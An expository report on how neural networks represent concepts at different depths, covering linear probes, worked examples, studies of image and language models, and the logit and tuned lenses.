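# How concept representations change across depth in deep networks

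## What a layer holds and how it is read

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of processing steps called layers. Its designers choose the form of each layer, and training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Nobody prescribes what the middle layers should compute, yet the numbers passed between layers differ in regular ways between, for example, praise and complaint, or true and false statements. Researchers call such a regularity the network's representation of a concept. The representation changes from the first layer to the last, and researchers disagree about how. This disagreement matters in practice because anyone who wants to monitor a language model for deception has to choose which layer to examine.

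Here, a concept is a property of the input or of the model's situation that a person can name and label, such as sentiment or truth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines the term more broadly, as any reusable unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. This report uses the narrower definition because most of the evidence comes from labelled examples, and people can't label a property they have no name for.

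### Layers, activations and relative depth

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, one common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token position, called its activation at that position. The list can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, so researchers describe activations in terms of distances, directions and planes. Each list has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

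Large language models have from about twenty layers to over a hundred, and GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) has 96, so "layer 20" means little by itself. Relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, lets us compare models of different lengths. For example, layer 24 of GPT-3 and layer 8 of a 32-layer model are both at relative depth 0.25. Some evidence supports this comparison. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps from every layer of a shallow model to every layer of an independently trained deeper one, and found the best matches at equal relative depth. They tested only particular models, though, and equal relative depth does not guarantee that two layers do the same thing.

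### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Writing h(l) for the vector that enters layer l at some position, a(l) for the attention output and m(l) for the MLP output, the update is

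h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l).

Attention computes a(l) from rescaled copies of h(l) and the vectors at earlier positions, and the MLP computes m(l) from a rescaled copy of h(l) + a(l). The layer's contribution is the difference h(l+1) − h(l), so the vector after the last layer equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. What one layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite.

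Take the sentence "The baseball player swung the bat", with each word as one token. The model first looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each of the six tokens. Apart from any position information, the vector for "bat" is the same at this point as it would be in a sentence about caves. It may carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, as Keller and Eisenmann describe for the same word. In some later layer, attention at the position of "bat" gives a high weight to "baseball" and copies information from that position. MLPs at the position of "bat" can then strengthen the sporting features and cancel the animal ones. Other layers add information that helps predict the continuation. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at "bat" once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table of weights, to get one score for every token in the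 vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the seventh token.

DeepSeek (2026) replaced the single stream in its DeepSeek-V4 models with several parallel ones, which every layer mixes before it adds its output. The difference between successive states therefore includes the effect of the mixing as well as the layer's contribution, and an investigator who wants one vector per layer has to decide how to combine the streams. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, report that leading developers increasingly adopt such designs. They also found that models with four streams and no mixing performed about as well as models with DeepSeek's constrained mixing. Without mixing, each stream is again a plain sum.

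### Concepts as directions

It would be convenient if each number in an activation stood for one concept. In the residual stream there is no reason to expect it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour untouched, so the individual coordinates have no special standing. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector w of the same length as the activation h, and the projection

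w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

measures how far the activation extends along it. To claim that sentiment is a direction is to claim that some fixed w gives high projections for positive text and low ones for negative text. Many authors mean something stronger as well, namely that adding w to the activation pushes the model's output towards the positive.

The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that directions describe some concepts well. They judge that the evidence supports the weak version and counts against the strong one, since networks arrange certain concepts along curved surfaces or spread them over several interacting subspaces. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) divides the claim further into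 hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. Even when a direction works, it may not be the only place where the model represents the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests. A projection onto a direction may also pick up a little of other concepts, because a network may well represent more concepts than it has dimensions, and their directions then cannot all be at right angles.

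### Probes and linear readability

A concept is linearly readable at a layer if a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, compared with a threshold, tells the inputs that have the concept from those that lack it. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations while leaving the network itself alone. For a concept with two values the standard choice is logistic regression on the activation h of one layer:

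p(concept present | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

The probe learns the weights w and the offset b from labelled examples, and it predicts that the concept is present when w · h + b is above zero. For more than two classes, a weight matrix and a softmax replace the single vector. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a separate probe at every layer and compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. A low score is therefore unlikely to result from bad luck in training, although too few examples can still cause one.

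In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) used the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, each of which belongs to one of five traits such as extraversion. They passed every statement through several language models of two to eight billion parameters and trained a five-way probe at each layer on the residual stream of the final token. Accuracy rose steeply, was high by a relative depth of about 0.2, and stayed high to the last layer. They had named the five traits in the prompt and asked the model to pick one, so the result may not hold for text that the model reads without having to classify it. Their main model, Llama 3 8B, has activations of 4,096 numbers, and in a space that large a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 60 points, including a random one. Only accuracy on statements left out of the fitting is therefore meaningful, so they held out each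 statement in turn.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer's activation has just two numbers. The first is 1 if a phrase contains "not" and 0 otherwise; the second is 1 if its adjective is "bad" and 0 if it is "good". The concept of negative sentiment applies to "not good" at (1, 0) and "bad" at (0, 1), but not to "good" at (0, 0) or "not bad" at (1, 1).

No line separates the two classes. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a short proof of this result, which goes back to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969. A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need b < 0 for "good", w₁ + b > 0 for "not good", w₂ + b > 0 for "bad" and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for "not bad". Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, which contradicts the last condition. Logistic regression on these four points converges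 to zero for all weights and gives every phrase a probability of one half.

Now let an MLP act on the activation (x₁, x₂). It has two hidden units, u = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) and v = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 0.5), and adds 4(u + v) to both coordinates.

| Phrase | Activation at layer l | u and v | MLP output | Activation at layer l+1 | Sum of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
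| not bad | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| not good | (1, 0) | 0.5 and 0 | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | 5 |
| bad | (0, 1) | 0 and 0.5 | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | 5 |

At the next layer, negative sentiment has become a direction, and a probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −3.5 classifies all four correctly. It assigns negative sentiment a probability of 0.03 for "good", 0.18 for "not bad" and 0.82 for each of the other two.

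### Information present and information accessible

The MLP in the example made sentiment readable with a weighted sum, without adding information about the phrases. All four points are distinct in both layers, so someone who knew the coding could have named the sentiment from either one. A layer can also make a concept easier to read while discarding information. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) works through a variant that keeps only hidden units like u and v. In that variant, "good" and "not bad" land on the same point, and a line still separates the two classes.

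By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries at most as much information about X as Y does. Alain and Bengio apply this to a network that detects lions in photographs. Whether there is a lion is at most one bit of information, which the pixels already contain, and no layer can add to it. They explain that linear classifiers work better on deeper layers because networks distil representations that are convenient to compute with, which is different from adding information. This improvement can occur without training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with its weights still random, the error of their probes fell from 8% to 2% between the input and the later layers.

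Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. In a standard transformer with randomly initialized weights and ordinary training, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final activation at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from any single layer's activations by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the activation matches. Any information determined by a prompt's wording is therefore present at every layer, so a probe's failure at layer 3 does not show that the information is missing there. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) measures what does change as the uncertainty about a label minus the remaining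 loss of a decoder with limited power, and notes that this quantity, unlike total information, can grow from layer to layer. With a linear probe as the decoder, usable information in the sentiment example rises from zero bits to nearly one.

The inequality applies to all positions of a layer together, but most probes use the vector at a single position. The vector at "bat" contains no information about baseball until attention brings that information from other positions. When a probe at one position improves with depth, the information may have just arrived, or it may already have been there in a form that no weighted sum could extract.

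### What the readings can show, and where the views part

A probe shows that a concept is linearly readable, but controls and interventions are needed to find out whether the network uses it. Researchers also read layers in three other ways. Visualization shows which inputs excite a unit or how inputs cluster, but a flat plot of a space with thousands of dimensions can mislead. In Harada and Hamada's plots, the five traits blurred together in deep layers where probes could still separate them. Lenses translate an activation into the tokens it promotes, but work poorly for anything that no single token expresses. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation. Similarity scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) measure how similarly two layers or two networks arrange the same inputs, but do not identify the concepts responsible for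 the similarity.

Researchers have drawn four views from such readings. The first is that concepts build up with depth from simple to abstract. The second is that every layer holds a prediction of the output, which the next layer refines. The third is that the most abstract content is in the middle of the network, between early layers that stay close to the input and late layers that are close to the output. The fourth adds that different networks have similar representations in this middle part. The views partly overlap, and more than one could be true of the same network. They differ on whether the network uses the concepts a probe can read, whether a concept keeps its direction from layer to layer, and whether the later layers form new concepts or only adjust the output. They also differ on how much of the similarity between models remains after proper controls, and on the depth at which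 to look for truth, deception and other concepts that matter for safety.

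## The view that concepts build up from simple to abstract

According to the oldest of the four views, a network forms each concept at a characteristic depth, and harder concepts form later. The general argument for this view is that a layer can only combine what earlier layers have computed, so a concept that depends on other concepts must form after them. Negative sentiment in the "not bad" example above needed one such combination, and a concept that needs several in a row should need several layers. This argument only sets a minimum number of layers. It does not show that training spreads the work over the whole network, or that the concepts people consider hard are the ones that take a network more steps.

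### Edges, textures and objects in image networks

The classic pictures come from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which examines an eight-layer convolutional network trained on 1.3 million photographs to tell 1,000 classes apart. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. To find the pattern behind one strong response, Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. One of these operations, pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small region, so they recorded each value's position and put it back there.

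They did this for the nine strongest responses of randomly chosen filters. In layer 2, filters responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. In layer 3 they responded to textures such as mesh, in layer 4 to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and in layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards, in many poses. The reconstructions sometimes showed a common feature that was hard to see in the photographs alone. The nine image patches that excited one layer-5 filter seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it responded to the grass in the background. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a photograph with a grey square. A filter's activity fell strongly when the square hid the region shown in the reconstruction.

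Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, starts from an image and changes its pixels step by step to raise the activation of one unit. Zeiler and Fergus object that this produces a single ideal stimulus and does not show how far an input can vary before the unit stops responding. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) used this technique alongside inversion, which reconstructs an image from a layer's activations, in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*. They found that several layers retain photographically accurate information about the image. A layer with abstract features can therefore still hold much concrete detail.

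Alain and Bengio measured this progression with linear probes instead of judging it by eye. They used ResNet-50, an image network whose 16 blocks each add their output to a running total, much as transformer layers do. They trained a linear probe after each block to identify the object in the photograph. Probe error fell from 99% at the input to 77% after the eighth block and 31% after the last, rising only once, by one percentage point. Later probes had more features to use because the blocks widen from 256 to 2,048 channels, but width can't explain the whole improvement, since error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks of equal width. The training objective doesn't require the middle blocks to be linearly readable, because the loss depends only on the final output.

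This curve does not prove that the network builds objects out of parts. The probes predicted the same 1,000 classes as the network itself, so their error would also fall steadily if each block merely moved the activation closer to the final answer.

A convolutional network's architecture also largely forces this order. Its early filters cover only a small patch of the image, and a patch that contains half an ear is not enough to identify a dog. Vision transformers treat image patches like tokens, and attention can combine distant patches from the first layer on, so the order should disappear in these models if it is only a by-product of small filters. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, found that it persists in four vision transformers of 12 layers each. For every neuron in a layer's MLP output, they found the images that activated it most, out of about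 113,000. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to label the neuron with one of 20,000 common English words.

Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four models and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most prominent in early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated late ones. The number of different labels roughly doubled with depth, because early neurons often duplicate one another. In one model, 19 first-layer neurons were all labelled "green". DINOv2 partly departed from the pattern, as the images that most activated its neurons were most complex in the middle layers and became slightly simpler before the last layer. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only labels that scored above the average for their layer, which left about 320 of 768 neurons, so their result describes the neurons that are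 easiest to label.

### Grammar and meaning in BERT

Before neural networks became standard, language software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones labelled names, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles) and determined which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for the same order in BERT, an early transformer from Google. They trained classifiers for eight such tasks on its activations. Each classifier received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

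Since information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, they did not rely on separate probes for each layer. Their first measure gives the classifier a weighted average of all layers,

h = γ (s₀h(0) + s₁h(1) + … + s_L h(L)),

where γ is a scaling factor and the weights s are positive and sum to one. Training sets these weights together with the classifier. The centre of gravity, 0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + … + L·s_L, is then the average layer on which the classifier draws.

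The second measure uses a series of classifiers, each of which sees one more layer than the last. Writing Δ(l) for the gain in score when layer l becomes available, the expected layer is

(1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + L·Δ(L)) / (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L)).

Suppose a classifier scores 0.60 using only the embeddings, 0.80 with layer 1 added, 0.90 with layer 2 added as well, and no higher with later layers. The gains are 0.20 and 0.10, so the expected layer is (0.20 + 2 × 0.10) / 0.30, or about 1.3. The measure excludes the 0.60 that the classifier scores from the embeddings alone.

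On both measures, part-of-speech tags came earliest in the 24-layer BERT, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. A 12-layer version gave the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth.

The two measures gave different depths for many tasks. The largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this difference to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many of the examples. For instance, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at the embeddings. A task's measured depth therefore depends partly on how many hard examples the test set contains. Some tasks had no clear depth. For relations between two nouns, the weights were almost even across the layers and the score kept improving nearly to the top layer.

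Individual sentences could also break the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", classifiers on the early layers labelled "Toronto" as a place. After deeper layers represented Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. The semantic role helped determine what kind of name "Toronto" was, although the traditional pipeline classifies names before roles. The order holds on average, but BERT does not have to finish one stage before starting the next.

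### Facts, sentiment and reasoning in larger models

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, applied the idea to modern language models. They trained a linear probe at every layer of nine models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on nine datasets with yes-or-no labels. Three datasets concern facts, four concern sentiment, sarcasm or hate speech, and two require reasoning. They defined a jumping point as the first relative depth at which accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the previous layer, and a converging point meant to mark where accuracy levels off.

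The table gives the percentage accuracy of their probes for the 28-layer Gemma 7B. Cities has statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", IMDb has film reviews, and Counterfact has more varied factual claims. StrategyQA has questions that take several unstated steps to answer, such as whether a llama could give birth twice during a certain war. Coinflip has questions about whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others do not.

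| Dataset | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 59 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| IMDb | 73 | 90 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Counterfact | 50 | 70 | 84 | 81 | 78 | 73 |
| StrategyQA | 52 | 62 | 66 | 73 | 68 | 60 |
| Coinflip | 69 | 61 | 77 | 88 | 79 | 57 |

This is what the view predicts, at least up to two thirds of the depth. Simple facts and sentiment are readable after a quarter of the network, while the two reasoning tasks peak much later. Coinflip fits the general argument especially well because its answer depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which no weighted sum of the individual flips can give. This is the same problem as "not bad", but with more terms. The fall in the last layers is common in language models and is a main argument that the most abstract layers lie in the middle.

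The study is weaker on the claim that harder concepts come later, because testing it requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on depth. Jin and colleagues call a dataset easy if probes succeed at early or middle layers and complex if they succeed only later or not at all, which makes the claim partly true by definition. They also measured difficulty independently, by asking three chat models the questions. The models' average accuracy ranged from 59% on Coinflip to 94% on IMDb, broadly in line with the probe results. But Sarcasm was the third hardest dataset for the chat models, at 66%, while Gemma 7B's probes reached 89% on it within the first quarter of the layers.

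CommonClaim, a set of everyday statements, was the second hardest dataset for the chat models. Jin and colleagues say that language models already understand it in shallow layers, but their results suggest otherwise. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, the probe was right 74% of the time, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.05. A probe gets such a result if it gives nearly every statement the more common label. By half depth, the F1 score was 0.50 and the accuracy was almost unchanged, so the flat accuracy curve is poor evidence for early understanding.

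### How word pieces become words

Researchers have used interventions as well as probes to show how the first layers of language models form one representation from others. One such process is detokenization, in which a model joins tokens that are only pieces of a word. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found part of the mechanism in the weights of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, without running it on any text. Attention in its first layer favours nearby positions regardless of the tokens. Some of the layer's attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention, also favour tokens that belong together. For the token "iens", two heads most favour the earlier token "sap", as in "sapiens".

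Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the mechanism by copying activations between runs. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them in two. If the model joins the pieces well, the vector at the last piece should be close to the vector for the intact word. It was close for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but far for "error", split into "err" and "or". The two splits share their last piece, so any difference must start with the first. Busigin and Pinter then copied the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from successful runs into failed ones. On average over thousands of such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap to the successful word.

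For pairs that share the first piece instead, the same swap closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of that layer closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the first piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. In ordinary two-word sequences, which have no word to assemble, copying the attention output had about an eighth of the effect.

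The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but at different depths. Models with rotary position embeddings, which give attention direct access to the distance between tokens, took 1 to 5 layers to close most of the gap. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took 5 to 10. Words split into more pieces also took more layers. In Llama 2 7B, two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. The method compares each split word with an intact version, so it can't cover rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits.

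These results are strong evidence that networks represent simple parts in earlier layers than the wholes made from them. They fit less well with the claim that each concept forms at a fixed depth. If "table" is a single token, the model can look up a vector for the whole word before the first layer, but if the word is split into "ta" and "ble", the model has to combine them, and the number of layers this takes depends on the architecture.

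### Models with and without an encoder

Multimodal models provide something close to a natural experiment. Many of them pass an image or a sound through an encoder, a separate network already trained to recognise things, before the language model receives it. Others have no encoder, and the transformer receives image patches or short audio frames after only a light conversion. If abstract concepts need a certain amount of sequential processing, the transformer in a model without an encoder should have to do the processing that an encoder would otherwise do.

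Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, compared the two kinds on 31 concepts that can be both seen and heard, such as cows and sirens, using 40 images and 40 audio clips for each. At every layer, they averaged the activations over all image or audio positions and trained a linear probe to name the concept. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

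| Model and input | Encoder | Layer 0 | Peak | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, audio | no | 5.2% | 87.7% at layer 6 | 36.1% at the last layer |
| Gemma 4 12B, images | no | 8.4% | 95.5% at layer 21 | |
| Fuyu, images | no | 9.7% | 91.3% at layer 32 | |
| EVE, images | no | 23.5% | 92.6% at layer 23 | |
| Qwen2-Audio, audio | yes | 96.8% | above 97% | stays above 97% |
| Qwen3-VL, images | yes | 94.2% | | |

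The order of processing also resembled that of an encoder. Ogata and Nakashima used CKA to compare each model's layers with those of the vision transformer DINOv2. In models without an encoder, the first layers were most similar to DINOv2's first layers, and later layers matched later ones. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, the transformer's input already matched DINOv2's layer 19. Removing fine detail from the images changed the arrangement of activations in Gemma 4 about twice as much at layer 1 as at the last layer.

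They then added strong noise to the image positions at one layer at a time and asked Gemma 4 whether the thing shown was alive. Noise at any layer up to 22 reduced its accuracy to what it would get by always giving the more common answer. From layer 24 on, noise made almost no difference, presumably because the necessary information had already moved to other positions. In Chameleon, which receives images as discrete codes, the same transition occurred between layers 8 and 11.

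This comparison is better evidence for a build-up than a rising curve in a single model, because the rise is missing exactly where an encoder has already built up the concepts. It isn't a controlled comparison, though, as the models also differ in size and training data. The results also count against a fixed depth for each concept. Within Gemma 4, the same 31 concepts are most readable at layer 6 for audio input and at layer 21 for visual input. The audio result also shows that a network may form a readable concept and then not keep it in that form.

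### Where the order breaks down

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) used a scale of difficulty from outside the models, Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify tasks. Its six levels are remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. The researchers trained probes to predict the level of each of 1,128 questions from the activation at the final token. Accuracy first reached 90% at layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3 4B, at layer 4 of 32 in both Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, and at layer 11 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B. All six levels, including create, became readable at about the same early depth.

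This appears to contradict the view, but a model can recognise that a question calls for analysis without doing the analysis, and the level can often be inferred from the wording. A classifier that saw only which words each question contained was right 73% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The probes were somewhat more accurate, and most of their mistakes confused neighbouring levels. They measure the depth at which a model recognises the type of task. That depth should depend on the number of steps needed to work out the label, which may be small here even when the task itself is hard.

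Experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, varied the number of items a concept involves. For very short texts, probes read properties of a single item, such as whether an apple is edible, best at layers 2 to 7. They read relations between two items, such as whether an animal would eat a certain food, best at layers 8 to 12. They read the validity of analogies between four items, such as seed to tree and egg to chicken, best at layers 10 to 15. The view predicts this order, though the last two ranges overlap and the test used only fifty analogies.

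The same experiments produced two exceptions. When about a hundred words of filler followed the short text and the probe read the last word of the filler, every peak moved to deeper layers, even though the concepts were no more abstract than before and were only further back in the text. In the larger Llama 3.3 70B, with 80 layers, relations and analogies each had two peaks, around layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33, so a single characteristic depth describes them poorly. Qwen 2.5 72B showed the same double peak, but DeepSeek-V2.5 did not.

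Image networks also have an exception. Early interpretability researchers closely studied InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, but could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, where this view predicts the clearest object concepts. Many neurons in the network seemed to respond to unrelated things, and one famous neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If that were right, the build-up would end in a layer that researchers could not interpret by examining individual neurons.

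Cammarata, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that design problems in the architecture overloaded the later layers, and that weak tools made them look even less coherent than they were. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. In versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, Cammarata found that the smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts that the smaller networks would instead mix more unrelated things.

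Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis in an informal essay. If it holds, the order from simple to abstract continues to the last layer of a well-designed image network. The percentages depend on a judgement about what counts as one concept, and Cammarata says similar figures for language models change with the threshold. In a stricter test, other people would label neurons from the old and new networks without being told which network each neuron came from.

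## The view that each layer refines a running prediction

The steady fall in probe error in ResNet-50 also fits the view that each layer refines a running prediction, which researchers call iterative inference. In a language model, this means that the residual stream holds a rough prediction of the next token from early on and that each layer revises it. If this view is right, stopping a network halfway should give a rough version of its output.

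### Why residual connections suggest a draft

A transformer layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. In *interpreting GPT*, the blog post that introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist (2020) gives two reasons to expect layers to make small edits in shared coordinates. First, a layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so keeping information in the same form is easy to learn. Second, training usually penalises the squared size of the weights, which favours spreading a change over many layers. Roughly, one change of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while two changes of size ½ incur a total penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½. Neither reason is conclusive, because a network could compute the same outputs while rotating its vectors at every layer. Applying the unembedding matrix to the intermediate vectors would then give meaningless predictions.

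Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, put the argument in mathematical form for image networks. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, applied it to transformers. Let ℒ(h) be the loss that would result from applying the network's output step to h immediately, and let F(j) be what layer j adds. If the additions are small, the loss after the last layer L is approximately

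ℒ(h(L+1)) ≈ ℒ(h(l)) + F(l) · ∇ℒ(h(l)) + … + F(L) · ∇ℒ(h(L)).

Training lowers the left side, so it favours additions that point against the gradient ∇ℒ and immediately improve the running prediction. But training constrains only the sum, so one layer could make the prediction worse if later layers more than made up for it.

Whether each layer improves the running prediction therefore has to be measured. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, Belrose and colleagues found that every layer's addition pointed at least slightly against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarity between the two never exceeded 0.05 in size, but the alignment was still far stronger than chance would produce between vectors with over eight million entries, which cover all the token positions together. At most 0.25% of an addition's squared length lay along the gradient, so the rest could be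 doing work that doesn't directly improve the prediction. In image networks, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the first few layers mainly learned new representations and that most refinement happened in the higher layers.

### The logit lens

The model's output scores, called logits, can be written as a function of the vector at any layer l:

logits = Norm[h(l) + F(l) + F(l+1) + … + F(L)] W_U,

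where Norm is the final rescaling and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets all the later additions to zero:

LogitLens(h(l)) = Norm[h(l)] W_U.

The table uses an invented model with four layers and a three-token vocabulary. The prompt is "The Statue of Liberty is located in". Each cell lists the values for "the", "Paris" and "New", in that order, and the values leave out the rescaling.

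| Read after | Added to the scores | Running scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| Layer 1 | +1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Layer 2 | 0, +2, +2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Layer 3 | −1, 0, +2 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 |
| Layer 4 | 0, −1, +1 | 1, 1, 5 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 |

Layer 1 strengthens "the", which often follows "in". Layer 2 promotes place names, and the last two layers make "New", the first token of "New York City", the top prediction. Applying the logit lens after layer 2 amounts to deleting the last two rows.

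Real readings from the 48-layer version of GPT-2 looked similar. Using a passage about GPT-3, nostalgebraist found that the top token after "an aut" was at first "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token changed from "million" to a comma rather than to the correct "billion". Very early layers often gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right part of speech, and layers after that gave better guesses. By the middle layers, the final choice was usually among the top candidates.

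After the first layer, the readings almost never looked like the input token. This is puzzling because models often need to copy earlier words. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" only in its very last layers, even though the repetition was obvious. At the first "plasma", the word's own rank stayed unusually high through the layers, which may be how the model kept it available for copying. The residual stream evidently holds information needed later that is not part of the model's current best guess.

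### Where the logit lens fails

The method worked much worse on other models. It extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open family of models similar to GPT-3, and keeping the last layer in the calculation helped only partly. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022, Belrose and colleagues found that the top reading was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. If these readings were draft predictions, the models would often be predicting that the current token repeats.

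Even plausible readings can be systematically biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average final output. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. A bias this large undermines the idea that the readings show a belief changing with new evidence, because a rational belief should not shift in a predictable direction.

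One cause is that later layers may add the same amount to a token's score on every prompt. If layer 4 in the illustration always added 3 to the score of "the", training would make the earlier layers keep that score lower to compensate, and the logit lens would give "the" too low a score at all of them. Another cause is that activations are arranged differently at different depths, so the unembedding matrix may decode the earlier ones incorrectly.

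### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both causes with an affine map for each layer, which consists of a matrix A and an offset b:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) h(l) + b(l)).

Belrose and colleagues call this map a translator. They start it at the identity, which reproduces the logit lens, and leave the model's own weights alone. Training then minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q,

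KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The target is the model's own output instead of the correct next token, so the lens has no incentive to learn facts about language that the model has not computed.

The tuned lens predicted real text better than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and of a model with 20 billion parameters. Its predictions improved steadily with depth and were much less biased, and it gave sensible readings for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. To test whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in layer 18 of a small Pythia model that most affected the lens, then replaced the activation's component along each direction with its average value. Replacements that changed the lens's reading more also tended to change the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

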